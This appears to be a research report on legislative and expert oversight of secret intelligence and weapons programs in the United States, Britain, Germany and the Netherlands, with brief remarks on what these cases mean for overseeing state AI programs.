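In 1988 the Reagan administration wanted to remove Panama's military ruler, Manuel Noriega. The Senate Intelligence Committee accepted two presidential findings that authorized propaganda and nonlethal help for his opponents. A third finding directed the CIA to work with Panamanian officers to remove him, by force if necessary. That finding ruled out helping with an assassination but acknowledged that Noriega might die. According to Snider, the committee voted 13 to 1 to have its chairman, David Boren, ask Reagan to withdraw the third finding. The administration thought the committee was overreacting, but it promised to warn Noriega if it learned that groups working with the CIA planned to kill him. It also put more money into nonlethal aid.

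The committee had changed the plan, though not necessarily for the better. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush wrote that the promise no longer held, and the committee replied that it had never meant to require such warnings. After a coup against Noriega failed that October, Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, blamed the committee for worrying about assassination and cutting the program's funding. Boren answered that the administration had received "all the money and authority" it wanted. The plotters had turned down the CIA's help, which weakens Scowcroft's complaint.

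After the Iran-Contra affair, the committee began reviewing every covert action quarterly, and the two committees refused to fund some new proposals. Snider concludes that when a committee still objects after talks, most administrations back off, though this has not happened often. The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay claims that programs facing strong reservations are "almost always aborted or greatly modified".

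Both authors had worked for the Senate committee, so they had reason to think well of it. Snider also discusses only covert actions that were already public, which leaves out the quiet cancellations that would best support his conclusion. But he could use the CIA's records, and the Panama case includes a recorded vote. Scowcroft's complaint is also useful evidence because, although he may have been shifting blame, he had no motive to flatter the committee.

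There is less evidence about technical programs. Snider reports that the staff who followed spy satellites and similar systems gained considerable influence over them because members found the subject arcane. The staff mostly used this influence in annual budget negotiations, which left little public evidence.

Legislators also used secret budgets to enlarge programs. In the 1980s Representative Charles Wilson got $40 million added for Afghan rebels fighting the Soviet army, mostly for antiaircraft guns that the CIA at first considered unsuitable.

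Two of the best-known cutoffs were public laws. In 1976 Congress banned covert aid to two factions in Angola, and in 1984 it banned spending intelligence money to support the Contras. White House staff evaded the second ban by raising money from foreign governments and private donors. Some CIA officers who knew about this gave Congress false or misleading answers.

### The study of CIA interrogations

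In 2002 the CIA began holding suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad and using brutal methods on some of them, including waterboarding, which simulates drowning. Until September 2006 it briefed only the chair and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee on the program. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told the full committee hours before President Bush disclosed the program publicly. Feinstein (2014), in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*, recalled that Hayden mentioned a "tummy slap" and presented the methods as minimally harmful. A former head of the CIA's congressional office told Snider that the committees had received briefings on detainees and shown little interest. If Feinstein is right, most members of the Senate committee had no chance to show interest before September 2006.

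In 2005 CIA officials destroyed videotapes of the interrogations of two detainees, over the objections of the White House counsel and the Director of National Intelligence. CIA records show that shortly before, the agency's lawyers had worried that Congress might find out about the tapes. The Senate Intelligence Committee learned of the destruction from the *New York Times* in December 2007. CIA Director Michael Hayden defended it partly by saying that Congress had not asked for the tapes, but the committee had not known they existed. He offered to show the committee the cables describing the same sessions.

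Senator Jay Rockefeller, by then the chairman, and Vice Chairman Kit Bond each assigned two staff members to read the cables. The cables described round-the-clock interrogations that were far harsher than Hayden had told the committee. In March 2009, the committee, now chaired by Dianne Feinstein, voted 14 to 1 to study the whole program.

The committee's staff had to work in a building the CIA leased, where the agency's contractors read every document before releasing it. The CIA eventually supplied more than six million pages without an index. In August 2009 the Justice Department widened a criminal investigation into the interrogations. Bond then withdrew the Republican staff, and the CIA would not instruct its employees to give interviews. The remaining staff relied on cables, emails and records of interviews that the CIA's inspector general and historians had conducted earlier.

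Feinstein described the disputes over access in a March 2014 speech, *Feinstein Statement on Intel Committee's CIA Detention, Interrogation Report*. In 2010 CIA personnel twice removed documents from the committee's computer system, about 920 documents or pages in total, and the agency later apologized. The committee's staff found drafts of an internal CIA review, begun under Director Leon Panetta, that acknowledged significant wrongdoing. When most of these drafts disappeared from the system too, the staff took a partial printout back to the Senate. They skipped the agreed CIA check on papers leaving the building, though Feinstein said they had blacked out the sensitive names.

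In January 2014 John Brennan, the CIA's director, told Feinstein that his personnel had searched the committee's computers to find out whether its staff had the review. The agency's acting general counsel then reported the staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. He had been the chief lawyer of the unit that ran the interrogations, and the study named him more than 1,600 times. In the CIA's *Message from the Director* (2014), Brennan praised congressional oversight for making the agency better. But Truthout's *New Sparks Fly Between CIA, Senate Intelligence Committee* reports that he refused in a closed meeting to tell senators who had authorized the search. That July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and Brennan apologized. The Justice Department prosecuted no one from the agency or the committee.

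### Findings, rebuttals and results

The committee approved the 6,700-page study in December 2012 by 9 votes to 6. After months of argument over deletions, it published a summary of about 500 pages on December 9, 2014. The staff had checked 20 counterterrorism successes that the CIA credited to its harsh methods. In each case, they found that the government had the information from another source, that the detainee's information had played no part, or that the supposed plot posed no real threat. The study also found that the CIA had given inaccurate information about the program to the White House, the Justice Department and Congress.

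Good Morning America quotes Brennan's reply that interrogations of detainees subjected to these methods did produce intelligence that saved lives. He also said nobody could know whether the methods themselves were the cause, according to Roll Call (2014), and rejected the charge that the CIA had repeatedly and intentionally misled people. Six Republican senators signed a dissent, according to Document Afterlives. Fortune's *Senate torture report describes CIA interrogation program* (2014) says the dissent is more than 100 pages long and reports the defenders' argument that the program produced much of the information used to break up al-Qaeda's leadership. Human Rights First's *Senate Report on CIA Torture*, an advocacy group's guide, notes that both rebuttals concede significant mistakes.

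The lack of new interviews matters most for the charge of deliberate deception, because committee staff could compare an official's testimony with the cables but could not ask what the official had believed. It matters much less for the findings about what interrogators did. Brennan's uncertainty about cause and effect is hard to reconcile with the CIA's earlier assurances that the methods were necessary, but it does not prove the committee's conclusion that they were ineffective.

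The study did not end the program. *Statement from Director Brennan on the SSCI Study* (Brennan, 2014) dates the last use of the methods to December 2007, and President Obama banned them in January 2009, two months before the study began. The staff, working in secret, established what had happened and prompted the CIA to draw up its own reforms.

Publication let outsiders compare the CIA's claims with its records and gave the rest of Congress grounds to act. In her foreword to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), Feinstein warned that a future president could reverse Obama's order "with the stroke of a pen" and asked for a law. In 2015, Congress passed one that limits interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual. Publication did less to establish individual responsibility. The Intercept's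 *CIA Director Owes Answers on Accountability for Torture* (2016) describes Senator Ron Wyden still asking Brennan whether anyone had been held accountable.

In *Additional Views*, Rockefeller called the study the deepest oversight the committee had ever undertaken. The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay calls the result "poisonous" for both the committee and the CIA.

### Watching drone strikes

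The CIA began killing suspected militants in Pakistan with drones in 2004. At first the committees mostly heard about strikes afterward. In the Los Angeles Times' *Congress zooms in on drone killings* (2012), a former senior CIA official who left in 2009 says no staff member ever came to watch the video. Feinstein asked for closer reviews, and Airwars infers from her account that they began in January 2010.

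About once a month, staff from both committees went to CIA headquarters to watch video of recent strikes and read the intelligence behind them. They sometimes also saw telephone intercepts and the CIA's assessment of who had died. By February 2013 the Senate committee's staff had held 35 of these meetings.

Accounts differ on how much the staff saw. In *With less oversight, activists fear more civilian casualties from drone strikes*, Dilanian and Regan (2015) report that the staff watched every strike in Pakistan and Yemen. *CIA's efforts stem scrutiny of strikes*, a *New York Times* report reprinted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, says they saw selected strikes and a sample of the intelligence. It adds that they did not see the CIA's internal cables, which had been the best evidence in the interrogation study.

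Congressional officials told the Los Angeles Times that the reviews had made the CIA more careful, but struggled to name anything the agency had changed. One senior staff member did not recall seeing anything inappropriate. Another said he was "not an imagery analyst" and could check only whether the CIA's description roughly matched what he saw.

A strike on June 4, 2012 shows how video could mislead the committee staff who review it. Aides said the video showed that the strike killed only Abu Yahya al-Libi, al-Qaeda's second-in-command. Field research by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and several news reports suggest that the missile was the last in a series that killed 14 to 18 people, some of them rescuers. If both accounts are right, the staff saw only the end of the attack. The CIA said it gives the committees accurate information.

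The committees could have checked some claims with outside investigators. The Bureau contacted four other organizations that had investigated civilian deaths on the ground in Pakistan, and the committees had not asked any of them about their findings.

The committee also had trouble judging whether the strikes were legal. *Feinstein Statement on Intelligence Committee Oversight of Targeted Killings* (Goldsmith, 2013) reproduces Feinstein's complaint that until that month the committee had seen only two of the nine Justice Department opinions it believed existed. The administration let senators read two more around the time of Brennan's confirmation hearing. Feinstein said that when she saw something wrong and asked to address it, she was "told no".

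The CIA had learned from the fight over interrogations to build good relations with the committees, and some members wanted it to kill more people. In 2013 Senator Richard Burr and Representative Mike Rogers complained that the agency had not yet killed Muhanad Mahmoud al-Farekh, an American who had joined al-Qaeda in Pakistan. Pakistani forces arrested him the next year, and he went on trial in New York.

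The reviews also depended on which agency fired the missile. When the military took over most drone strikes, in Iraq and Syria, congressional aides did not examine each one. Officials argued that there were too many strikes to review and that a drone strike deserved no more scrutiny than a bomber strike.

### Working conditions and party control

Overseers had the most effect when they could read original records instead of relying on officials' accounts, as in the Church Committee's inquiry. For a state AI program, the equivalent would be reading complete test logs instead of a presentation about them.

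A committee can use its control of funding to change or stop a program that needs more money. Snider notes that a committee can cut off a covert action in the next budget, but that Congress also gives presidents a reserve fund for starting operations during the year. A short operation may therefore end before the committee can cut its funding.

Support from both parties matters as well. Boren's committee had a Democratic majority and faced a Republican president, but it voted 13 to 1, so most of its Republicans objected too. The interrogation study began with similar support but lost much of it when Bond withdrew his staff, which made it easier for critics to dismiss the findings as partisan.

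Studies disagree about whether Congress investigates the executive more when different parties control the two branches. The political scientist David Mayhew found in *Divided We Govern* (1991) that investigations were about as common under unified government as under divided government. Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz found in 2008 that they were more frequent and more intensive under divided government. Such studies mainly count public investigations, so they provide little evidence about closed sessions. Feinstein's record suggests that it also matters whose program is under review. She exposed a program that had begun under a Republican president and had already ended, but defended the drone strikes while a president of her own party was still carrying them out. She also considered the strikes precise, so party loyalty need not explain the difference.

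The Senate committee's rules encourage cooperation. They limit the majority to one extra seat and give the vice chair control of 40 percent of the money for staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2022 Amy Zegart told Farrell, a political scientist, that the committee had worked hard to stay bipartisan. By then, the House committee had spent years fighting over Donald Trump and Russia. Its new Republican chairman, Mike Turner, promised to reduce the hostility, but Speaker Mike Johnson replaced him with Rick Crawford in January 2025.

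In December 2025 an admiral showed senior members of Congress from both parties a video of a military strike on a suspected drug boat, including a second attack that killed two survivors. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, called the attacks lawful. James Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, called the video one of the most troubling things he had seen in public service. Congress as a whole was less divided about access, and that month it withheld part of the defense secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon gave the armed services committees unedited video of such strikes. Both intelligence committees still produced their annual bills in 2026.

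### Plans that officials never propose

Oversight may have its largest effect on plans that never reach a committee. An official who expects hard questions about a plan's cost, risks or legality may drop it or make it safer. This leaves no vote or letter of protest, so a count of known objections would miss it.

Snider reports that the CIA tries to shape its proposals to avoid members' likely concerns. In 1978 its deputy director, Frank Carlucci, told the House committee that the 1974 reporting law had left the agency's capacity for covert action "moribund". His statement suggests that the law strongly deterred covert action, but he wanted it changed and may have exaggerated its effect. Having to get a president's signature for even minor operations may have discouraged officials as much as Congress did.

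Officials who expect objections may also hide a plan. In December 1985 Reagan ordered the CIA not to tell the committees about an arms shipment to Iran, partly for fear that they would object. The interrogation tapes may be another example of concealment. So a fall in the number of proposals would not prove that officials had abandoned any plans.

A researcher could look for evidence of deterrence by comparing declassified planning drafts from before and after officials discussed Congress. The files would need to show why a plan changed, since lawyers, fear of leaks or the president's own doubts could also have changed it. Interviews with former officials could help locate abandoned plans, but the researcher would need to check their memories against the files.

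Another test could use the 2018 law that exempted clandestine military cyber operations from the rules on covert action. If those rules had deterred officials, such operations should have increased more after 2018 than similar operations whose rules stayed the same. But the Trump administration also loosened its internal approval process for cyber operations that year, which might explain an increase instead. The figures are classified, so only people with the right clearances, such as committee staff, could run the comparison.

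## What was the British Parliament told about secret technology?

In the United States, voters elect the legislature and the president separately, and the two often want different things. In Britain, the prime minister and nearly all other ministers sit in Parliament, and they hold office because their party usually has a majority in the House of Commons. For members of Parliament (MPs) to cut off money for a secret program, some of the government's own supporters would have to vote against the ministers on whom their careers depend.

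The Commons has no equivalent of the American committees that authorize each program. It approves spending in large blocks, usually with little debate, and its Public Accounts Committee later examines how departments spent the money. MPs can question ministers in person every week, which members of Congress cannot do, but they have to know what to ask about. During the Cold War, ministers told MPs little about Britain's most expensive secret technology until it was too late for them to influence it.

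### The bomb

In October 1946 Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister), and another minister, Stafford Cripps, argued unsuccessfully that Britain could not afford a uranium enrichment plant, which would cost £30 million to £40 million over five years. On January 8, 1947, Prime Minister Clement Attlee and five other ministers authorized work on an atomic bomb at the only meeting their committee held. The British Academy's *Chronology* of British nuclear policy notes that the group did not include Dalton or Cripps.

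Sixteen months later, on May 12, 1948, the defence minister, A. V. Alexander, told the Commons that Britain was developing all types of modern weapons, including atomic ones, and that it would not be "in the public interest" to say more. MPs now knew that the program existed, but not what it cost. Attlee's governments hid spending that historians usually put at about £100 million. Winston Churchill, who led the opposition for the six years they were in power, did not receive a briefing on how they had hidden it until December 1951, after he had returned to office. Two days later he approved a test, and Britain exploded its first bomb in October 1952.

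The hydrogen bomb was less of a secret. Churchill's cabinet approved it in July 1954 and announced the decision in a defence paper the following February, three months before a general election, so voters could take it into account.

### Chevaline

Chevaline was an upgrade to Polaris, the American missile on Britain's four nuclear-armed submarines. It was meant to get British warheads past the defenses the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. Edward Heath, the Conservative prime minister, and three of his ministers approved its development in October 1973. Labour took office a few months later and continued it. Labour's manifesto for the October 1974 election renounced any move toward "a new generation of strategic nuclear weapons". In November Harold Wilson, the new prime minister, assured his cabinet that the planned improvements were "relatively cheap" and did not amount to a new generation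 of missiles. By 1977 the estimated cost had reached £810 million, and Wilson's successor, James Callaghan, decided with a small group of ministers to carry on.

On January 24, 1980, the Conservative defence secretary, Francis Pym, told the Commons the program's name, its purpose and its cost of about £1,000 million. He was opening the Commons' first debate on nuclear weapons in 15 years, according to Hansard (1980), the official record of Parliament. Britain had held three general elections since Heath approved the project. By then development was nearly complete, so MPs could comment on the spending but prevent very little of it. A week later Pym refused to say how much the government had spent each year, because the figures would reveal the project's timetable. That reason was weak, since he had already told the House that development was almost finished and that deployment would soon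 follow.

In January 1982 a defence minister, Lord Trenchard, told the House of Lords that the estimate for Chevaline had been £240 million when Labour made the main funding decision in 1974. Prices more than doubled over the next six years, so inflation explains a good part of the increase, but not all of it. Another peer asked when the government had first told Parliament about Chevaline. Trenchard did not have the date and promised to write (Hansard, 1982).

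The Public Accounts Committee criticized the Ministry of Defence that year for letting a project as large as Chevaline run for so long, and so far over its first estimate, without telling Parliament. The Navy put Chevaline into service that summer.

The leaders of both main parties had approved Chevaline and had little to gain from raising it, so the opposition failed in its parliamentary role of exposing what the government's own supporters would rather ignore. Pym probably disclosed the program partly because most of the growth in its cost had happened under Labour. He also wanted MPs to start thinking about a replacement for Polaris, which he expected to cost £4 billion to £5 billion. He gave them that figure before the government had chosen a system, which was a real improvement on the handling of Chevaline.

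MPs still complain about nuclear secrecy. UK Defence Journal's *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending* reports that the Public Accounts Committee found the Ministry of Defence does not give Parliament enough information about its nuclear programs. These programs cost £10.9 billion in 2024–25, or 18 percent of the defence budget. *The Compelling Case for Scrutiny of DNE* (2026), by British Pugwash, a group of scientists who campaign on nuclear weapons, says the ministry has withheld the dates when major upgrades should enter service. The ministry also published no annual update to Parliament on those upgrades for 2023 or 2024.

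### Zircon

After criticism of hidden weapons spending, the government promised to tell the Public Accounts Committee about any defence project costing more than £250 million, in secret if necessary. The journalist Duncan Campbell found that it had not told the committee about Zircon, a satellite to intercept communications for Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British counterpart of the NSA. Campbell put the cost at half a billion pounds, according to *Secret Society and Zircon*, a page on his website.

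Campbell had made a film about Zircon for the BBC and interviewed the committee's chairman, Robert Sheldon, for it. The government put pressure on the BBC, which shelved the film. Nigel Lawson, then Chancellor, later wrote that the government had "managed to lean on the BBC", in a passage quoted on the website of the Federation of American Scientists. Campbell published the story in the *New Statesman* magazine on January 23, 1987. Police searched the offices of the magazine and of BBC Scotland. The Speaker barred MPs from watching the film on Commons premises, so Campbell arranged a private showing nearby.

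Most of the evidence that the government broke its promise comes from Campbell himself. The police raids don't settle whether it did, because ministers would have wanted to protect a secret satellite whether or not they had told Sheldon about it. But nobody disputes that most MPs learned of Zircon from a magazine. One of them asked the Attorney General whether he would prosecute two former senior defence officials for telling Campbell that the satellite existed. If Campbell was right, serving officials had not given the committee that information.

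Britain never completed or launched Zircon, probably more because of its cost than because of the publicity. Campbell wrote in The Register (2015) that running it would have raised GCHQ's costs by a third.

### A committee for intelligence

Parliament had no intelligence committee until 1994, when a new law created the Intelligence and Security Committee. The same law gave GCHQ and the foreign intelligence service, MI6, a statutory basis for the first time. The committee's nine members came from both houses, but the prime minister appointed them and received their reports. They could examine the spending, administration and policy of GCHQ, MI6 and the domestic service, MI5, but not their operations. The head of an agency could also refuse to give them sensitive information.

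The Justice and Security Act 2013 made the Intelligence and Security Committee a committee of Parliament and removed the agency heads' power to refuse it information. Each house appoints its own members, but only from people the prime minister has nominated after consulting the leader of the opposition. The members elect their chair, and ministers cannot serve.

A senior minister can still withhold information from the committee if it is sensitive and national security requires withholding it, or if the minister would not think it proper to give it to an ordinary parliamentary committee. The 2013 act also let the committee look into operations, but normally only if the committee and the prime minister are both satisfied that the operation is over and is of significant national interest. This condition suits a raid or a recruitment better than an AI system that an agency runs continuously,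 because the system's operation might never end.

The prime minister also makes the final decision on publication. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), the agencies request deletions and must show the committee what harm publishing each passage would do. If the committee rejects a request and the agency insists, the agency's head must appear before it to argue the case. The committee can publish only after the prime minister has confirmed that nothing harmful remains, or after it has removed what he objects to. Asterisks show readers where text has been cut.

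The prime minister can also use this power to delay a report. The committee sent a report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019, and he did not clear it before the general election that December. He did not get a new committee in place until July 2020, and it published the report within days. Johnson tried to install a chair of his choosing, but the members elected another Conservative, Julian Lewis, with opposition votes. Johnson expelled Lewis from the parliamentary party, but Lewis remained chair.

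### What it knew about GCHQ

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied. Some described a GCHQ program called Tempora, which tapped the fiber-optic cables that carry internet traffic in and out of Britain and stored the contents for up to three days. The Intelligence and Security Committee had overseen GCHQ for 19 years and had never described such a program to Parliament.

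The public still does not know how much the committee's members had been told in private. They may have known what GCHQ could do without knowing the program's name or size. Chris Huhne, who sat in the cabinet and on the National Security Council until 2012, wrote that ministers in both had heard nothing about Tempora. If a cabinet minister could be unaware of it, a committee with a small staff could be too. Members may instead have known about the program and thought it unremarkable. In that case, the committee would have had access to the information, but voters would have had no way to judge what it did with that access.

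In July 2013 the committee rejected the allegation that GCHQ had used American data to get around British law. It then spent well over a year on a broader inquiry, and reported in March 2015 that GCHQ's bulk interception was not indiscriminate surveillance, because GCHQ tapped only a small share of the internet's cables and analysts read only a tiny fraction of what it collected. The committee also found that the agencies were not trying to evade the law, but that the law was so complicated and opaque that Parliament should replace it with a single act setting out the agencies' intrusive powers. Parliament passed such an act in 2016, partly because of the report.

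In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a government may intercept communications in bulk, but ruled that Britain's previous system had violated the right to privacy. One serious fault, in the court's view, was that ministers rather than an independent body had approved the warrants. The committee had considered that question and preferred to leave the decision with ministers. Its inquiry did produce a clearer public account of bulk interception and a better law, but only after Snowden had made the subject impossible to avoid.

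### The witnesses it could not question

In 2007 the committee reported that it had found no evidence that British agencies were complicit in "extraordinary rendition", the secret transfer of prisoners to places where they faced torture. In 2011, during the Libyan revolution, papers found in Tripoli described MI6's part in sending a Gaddafi opponent and his pregnant wife to Libya in 2004. The government apologized to the couple in May 2018.

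The committee reopened the subject with its stronger powers and examined about 40,000 original documents. It published two reports in June 2018. In the first, which covered 2001 to 2010, it found 13 occasions when British personnel had witnessed mistreatment and 232 when they had supplied questions or intelligence to a foreign service after they knew or suspected mistreatment. In the second, on current policy, it found that the official guidance for staff needed improvement.

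These findings are far more serious than those of 2007, largely because the committee read the files. It also wanted to question officers involved at the time, but Theresa May's government refused access to some of them and set conditions for others that the committee thought would prevent a credible inquiry. The committee therefore stopped early and published what it had. The lack of interviews made it harder to say who was responsible, as it had in the Senate's study of CIA interrogations. An inquiry led by a judge might have filled that gap, but the government decided against one in 2019.

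### Staff, independence and the prime minister

The committee's recent complaints are about its own condition. Its staff are employees of the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of government, and since 2013 the committee has had to oversee parts of that department. Both sides agreed then that the staff should move out, and they never did. The annual report describes "exceptional pressure" on them and says that at times the committee could not perform its legal duties. Its resources have shrunk while the organizations it watches have grown:

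| | 2013 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's staff posts | 15.1 | 9 |
| Committee's annual budget | £1.84 million | £1.425 million |
| Joint Intelligence Organisation staff | Just over 50 | 116 |
| National Security Secretariat staff | Just over 100 | More than 233 |
| Homeland Security Group staff | Just over 500 | 1,229 |

The committee says it needs specialists to keep up with new technology but has too few posts to hire them. It also did not exist between May and December 2024, because Parliament had dissolved for an election and the new one was slow to appoint members. Its remit depends on a list of organizations in a 2013 memorandum with the prime minister, which the government had not revised by the time of the annual report. If ministers move security work to a department outside the list, oversight passes to an ordinary committee that cannot routinely handle secret papers.

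The Intelligence and Security Committee met the prime minister annually for its first 20 years, but after December 2014 it did not meet one for more than a decade. In 2025 its chair, Lord Beamish, publicly warned of an "oversight crisis", according to The Record's *British intelligence facing ‘oversight crisis’ from government interference*. Keir Starmer met the committee that July and promised to explore ways to make it independent. The government also granted a short-term increase in staff, and recruitment had begun by December, according to the committee's *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025).

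The larger changes have been slower. The committee expects that creating a separate office would require amending the 2013 act. In April 2026 an MP was still asking the Cabinet Office whether it had provided independent resources and what had happened to the memorandum. In another question, an MP asked for a power to summon witnesses and to punish intelligence officials who mislead the committee. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the 2013 act was designed to ensure the committee has the access it needs. Starmer has since left office, and Andy Burnham, who was prime minister by November 2026, inherited his promises.

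The government relies on the committee when it needs a body both houses will trust. In February 2026 the Commons demanded documents about Lord Mandelson, and the Cabinet Office consulted the committee on what to black out for national security. In November the department's top official, Little (2026), wrote to Beamish that more documents might need to go through the same process.

The committee's latest inquiry into a technology was much less visible. It began studying the agencies' use of cloud computing in May 2021 and delivered its report to the prime minister in January 2026. The government replied two months later. Both documents are secret. In a three-sentence written statement, *Intelligence and Security Committee*, Starmer (2026) told Parliament only that they existed.

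## Do expert oversight bodies in other countries do better?

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee consists of part-time legislators and has nine staff posts. Several other democracies give part of the oversight to judges, lawyers and engineers. These experts generally see more raw material than legislators do, and some can stop an operation. But most only check whether surveillance is legal, which is a narrower job than judging whether a secret technology program is safe or worth its cost.

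### Germany

The German parliament, the Bundestag, elects a Parliamentary Control Panel from its own members to oversee the federal intelligence services, including the BND, the foreign service that intercepts communications abroad. The panel can demand files, question employees and enter the services' offices. Since a 2016 reform, it has had a full-time permanent commissioner, supported by staff, who investigates on its behalf. Members must keep what they learn secret, and they can publish an assessment only if two-thirds of those present agree.

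Germany's liberal Free Democrats argued in a bill (Deutscher Bundestag, 2020) that reforms of parliamentary oversight had come only after scandals broke, including one over American spying in Germany.

That scandal began with Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. The Bundestag opened an inquiry in March 2014 that lasted until 2017. It learned that the BND had been searching intercepted traffic for the NSA, using "selectors" such as phone numbers and email addresses that the Americans supplied. Some of these belonged to European governments and companies. The inquiry asked for the list, but the government refused and instead let a retired federal judge, Kurt Graulich, read the selectors that the BND had rejected and report on them. He concluded that the NSA had broken its agreements with Germany.

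Two groups of overseers went to court for the list and lost. The first was the G 10 Commission, a small part-time body that approved interceptions affecting people in Germany. In September 2016 Germany's constitutional court held that the commission had no standing to bring such a case (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2016). The second was the Greens and the Left Party, the two opposition parties on the inquiry. In October the same court decided that the government's interest in secrecy outweighed parliament's interest in the list, because Germany had promised the Americans not to share it and could reasonably fear that sharing it would harm future cooperation (Federal Constitutional Court, 2016). The judges also accepted that the United States had announced consequences if Germany handed it over. They saw no risk of a "vacuum" in oversight, since the inquiry had learned about the cooperation by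 other means.

Critics thought the court had conceded too much to the government. Von Achenbach and Nešković (2016), a legal scholar and a former federal judge, accuse it of diminishing parliament in *Selektoren-Urteil des BVerfG*. Graulich's report told the inquiry roughly what was on the list, but he was the only outsider allowed to read it, and the government had chosen him.

The Parliamentary Control Panel had more success examining the BND's own selectors, which no foreign partner could stop it from seeing. In 2016 its investigators reported that the BND had itself spied on some 3,300 targets connected with EU and NATO countries. The panel discovered this only after the NSA affair prompted it to look.

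### Judges for the BND

Journalists then challenged the law under which the BND spied on foreigners abroad. On May 19, 2020, the constitutional court ruled that the German constitution protects those people too, and found much of the law's section on foreign interception unconstitutional. People abroad rarely learn that the BND has intercepted their messages, so few can sue. The court therefore required independent bodies to check the interception on their behalf. It also told legislators to design the new oversight so that promises to foreign partners could not block it. A small expert body that kept strict secrecy could receive material that, four years earlier, the court had let the government keep from parliament.

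Parliament passed a new law in 2021, based on the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des BND-Gesetzes* (2021), and the Independent Control Council began work in January 2022. The Parliamentary Control Panel elects the council's six members, who have experience as senior federal judges, for 12 years. They approve certain measures before the BND uses them. A separate administrative staff within the council, including technical specialists, checks how the BND then collects and handles the data.

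Wetzling (2024) complains in *Bedingt kontrollfähig*, a paper for a Berlin think tank, that the council's early remit covered only the BND's interception and its hacking of foreigners' systems. It did not cover the purchase of personal data or the armed forces' own intelligence work. The law was also much looser on metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when, than on the content of messages. One of the council's officials argued in a law journal that these rules probably fell short of European human rights standards. Wetzling also judges that the council's advance checks were too shallow and that its procedure for objecting to the BND's actions was slow and complicated.

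Germany also still had two bodies doing similar work. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (2020), the same think tank under its earlier name, had warned that the council and the G 10 Commission would handle similar requests and deal with the same telecom companies, but have different powers. In October 2024 the constitutional court found fault with the commission as well, partly because its members served part-time. Mihr, Jung and Härting (2026) write in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* that the court gave legislators until the end of 2026 to fix the rules on interception. The government's draft ran to 707 pages, and outside groups had ten days to comment on it.

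The Bundestag passed the reform on November 13, 2026, by 309 votes to 190 (*Bundestag beschließt Nachrichtendienstreform*, 2026). It improves the rules on interception and also gives the services new powers. Under the cabinet's bill, the BND may disable the infrastructure of state-backed hackers or sabotage weapons facilities in defined circumstances, if the council approves (Großwald, *Berlin's Cabinet Adopts the Intelligence Reform Giving BND and BfV Active Measures*). The domestic service may use AI to analyze data (beck-aktuell, *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen*, 2026). The government wanted the council to oversee the domestic service as well as the BND (Rath, *Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung*, 2026).

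The government says this strengthens oversight and the Left Party says it makes oversight worse, according to Hausding (2026), *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*. Much of the argument is about the federal data protection commissioner, who used to inspect the services too. In May the outgoing commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called it "complete nonsense" to expand the services' powers while removing them from her office's supervision, according to heise online's *BfDI*. Her predecessor made a similar case in Kelber (2026), *Maßlos, unkontrolliert und intransparent*. The commissioner's position was already weak. heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner cannot sue for access to BND information* describes a ruling that she could object when the BND denied her access but could not take it to court.

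The services should find it harder to play a single strong council off against other overseers. But if the council misunderstands a technical system, nobody else may be able to notice. It will also have approved some operations that later go wrong, which could give it a reason to defend them, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy defended the program it had helped shape.

### The Netherlands

The Dutch split oversight between a body that approves operations in advance and another that reviews them afterward. A law that took effect in May 2018 let the country's two intelligence services intercept internet cable traffic in bulk. Voters had narrowly rejected the law in an advisory referendum that March. To offset the wider powers, the law created the TIB, a three-member board that rules on the most intrusive methods after a minister has authorized them. At least two members must have been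 judges, and in practice the third has been a technical expert. If the board finds an authorization unlawful, the service may not proceed.

The older body, the CTIVD, has reviewed the services since 2003. It can enter their computer systems and question their staff, and it employs its own technical specialists. It publishes its reports but puts what it cannot disclose in secret appendices. The House of Representatives nominates the members of both bodies from lists that senior judges and the national ombudsman help draw up. Parliament also has a secret committee of party leaders, whose other duties leave them little time for it.

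The TIB's first technical member was Ronald Prins, a founder of the security company Fox-IT. The board rejected early requests to tap cables because it considered them too broad. It also wanted to know the technical risks of a hacking operation, such as whether breaking into a server might damage it or expose people unconnected to the target. The services complained that they had to predict details they could not know until they were inside. Nearly three years after the law took effect, the services were still not using bulk cable interception as the law's drafters had intended.

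The services had a reasonable case. In 2021 a government-appointed evaluation committee found that the law did not fit the way cyber operations work. A hacker can move to a new server within hours, much faster than the services can get a request approved. That year the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines public spending, also found that the government had underestimated how far the law would reduce the services' effectiveness. Both findings suggest that the TIB had real power, but they don't show that it always used that power well.

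The CTIVD's best-known case concerned data that the services had collected by hacking. The services had to assess such data for relevance within a year and a half and destroy whatever was not relevant. In 2020 the CTIVD reported that they had declared entire bulk datasets relevant in order to keep them, although most of the people in them were of no interest to the services. It considered this unlawful. The ministers disagreed and kept the data, which they could do because its review reports were not binding. But the CTIVD's separate complaints department could issue binding decisions, and in June 2022, after a complaint from the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, it ordered the services to destroy five datasets.

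The reviewers found a technical abuse that legislators would probably have missed, but they needed almost two more years and a complaint from an outside group, Bits of Freedom, to stop it. The group could complain only because the CTIVD had published its findings.

In 2024 parliament passed a temporary law for investigations of countries that run offensive cyber programs, such as Russia and China. Under this law, the TIB checks less in advance, and the services can follow a target to a new server without asking again. In exchange, the CTIVD watches operations while they are under way and can order the services to stop them and delete data. The minister responsible for a service can appeal against either body's binding decisions to the country's highest administrative court.

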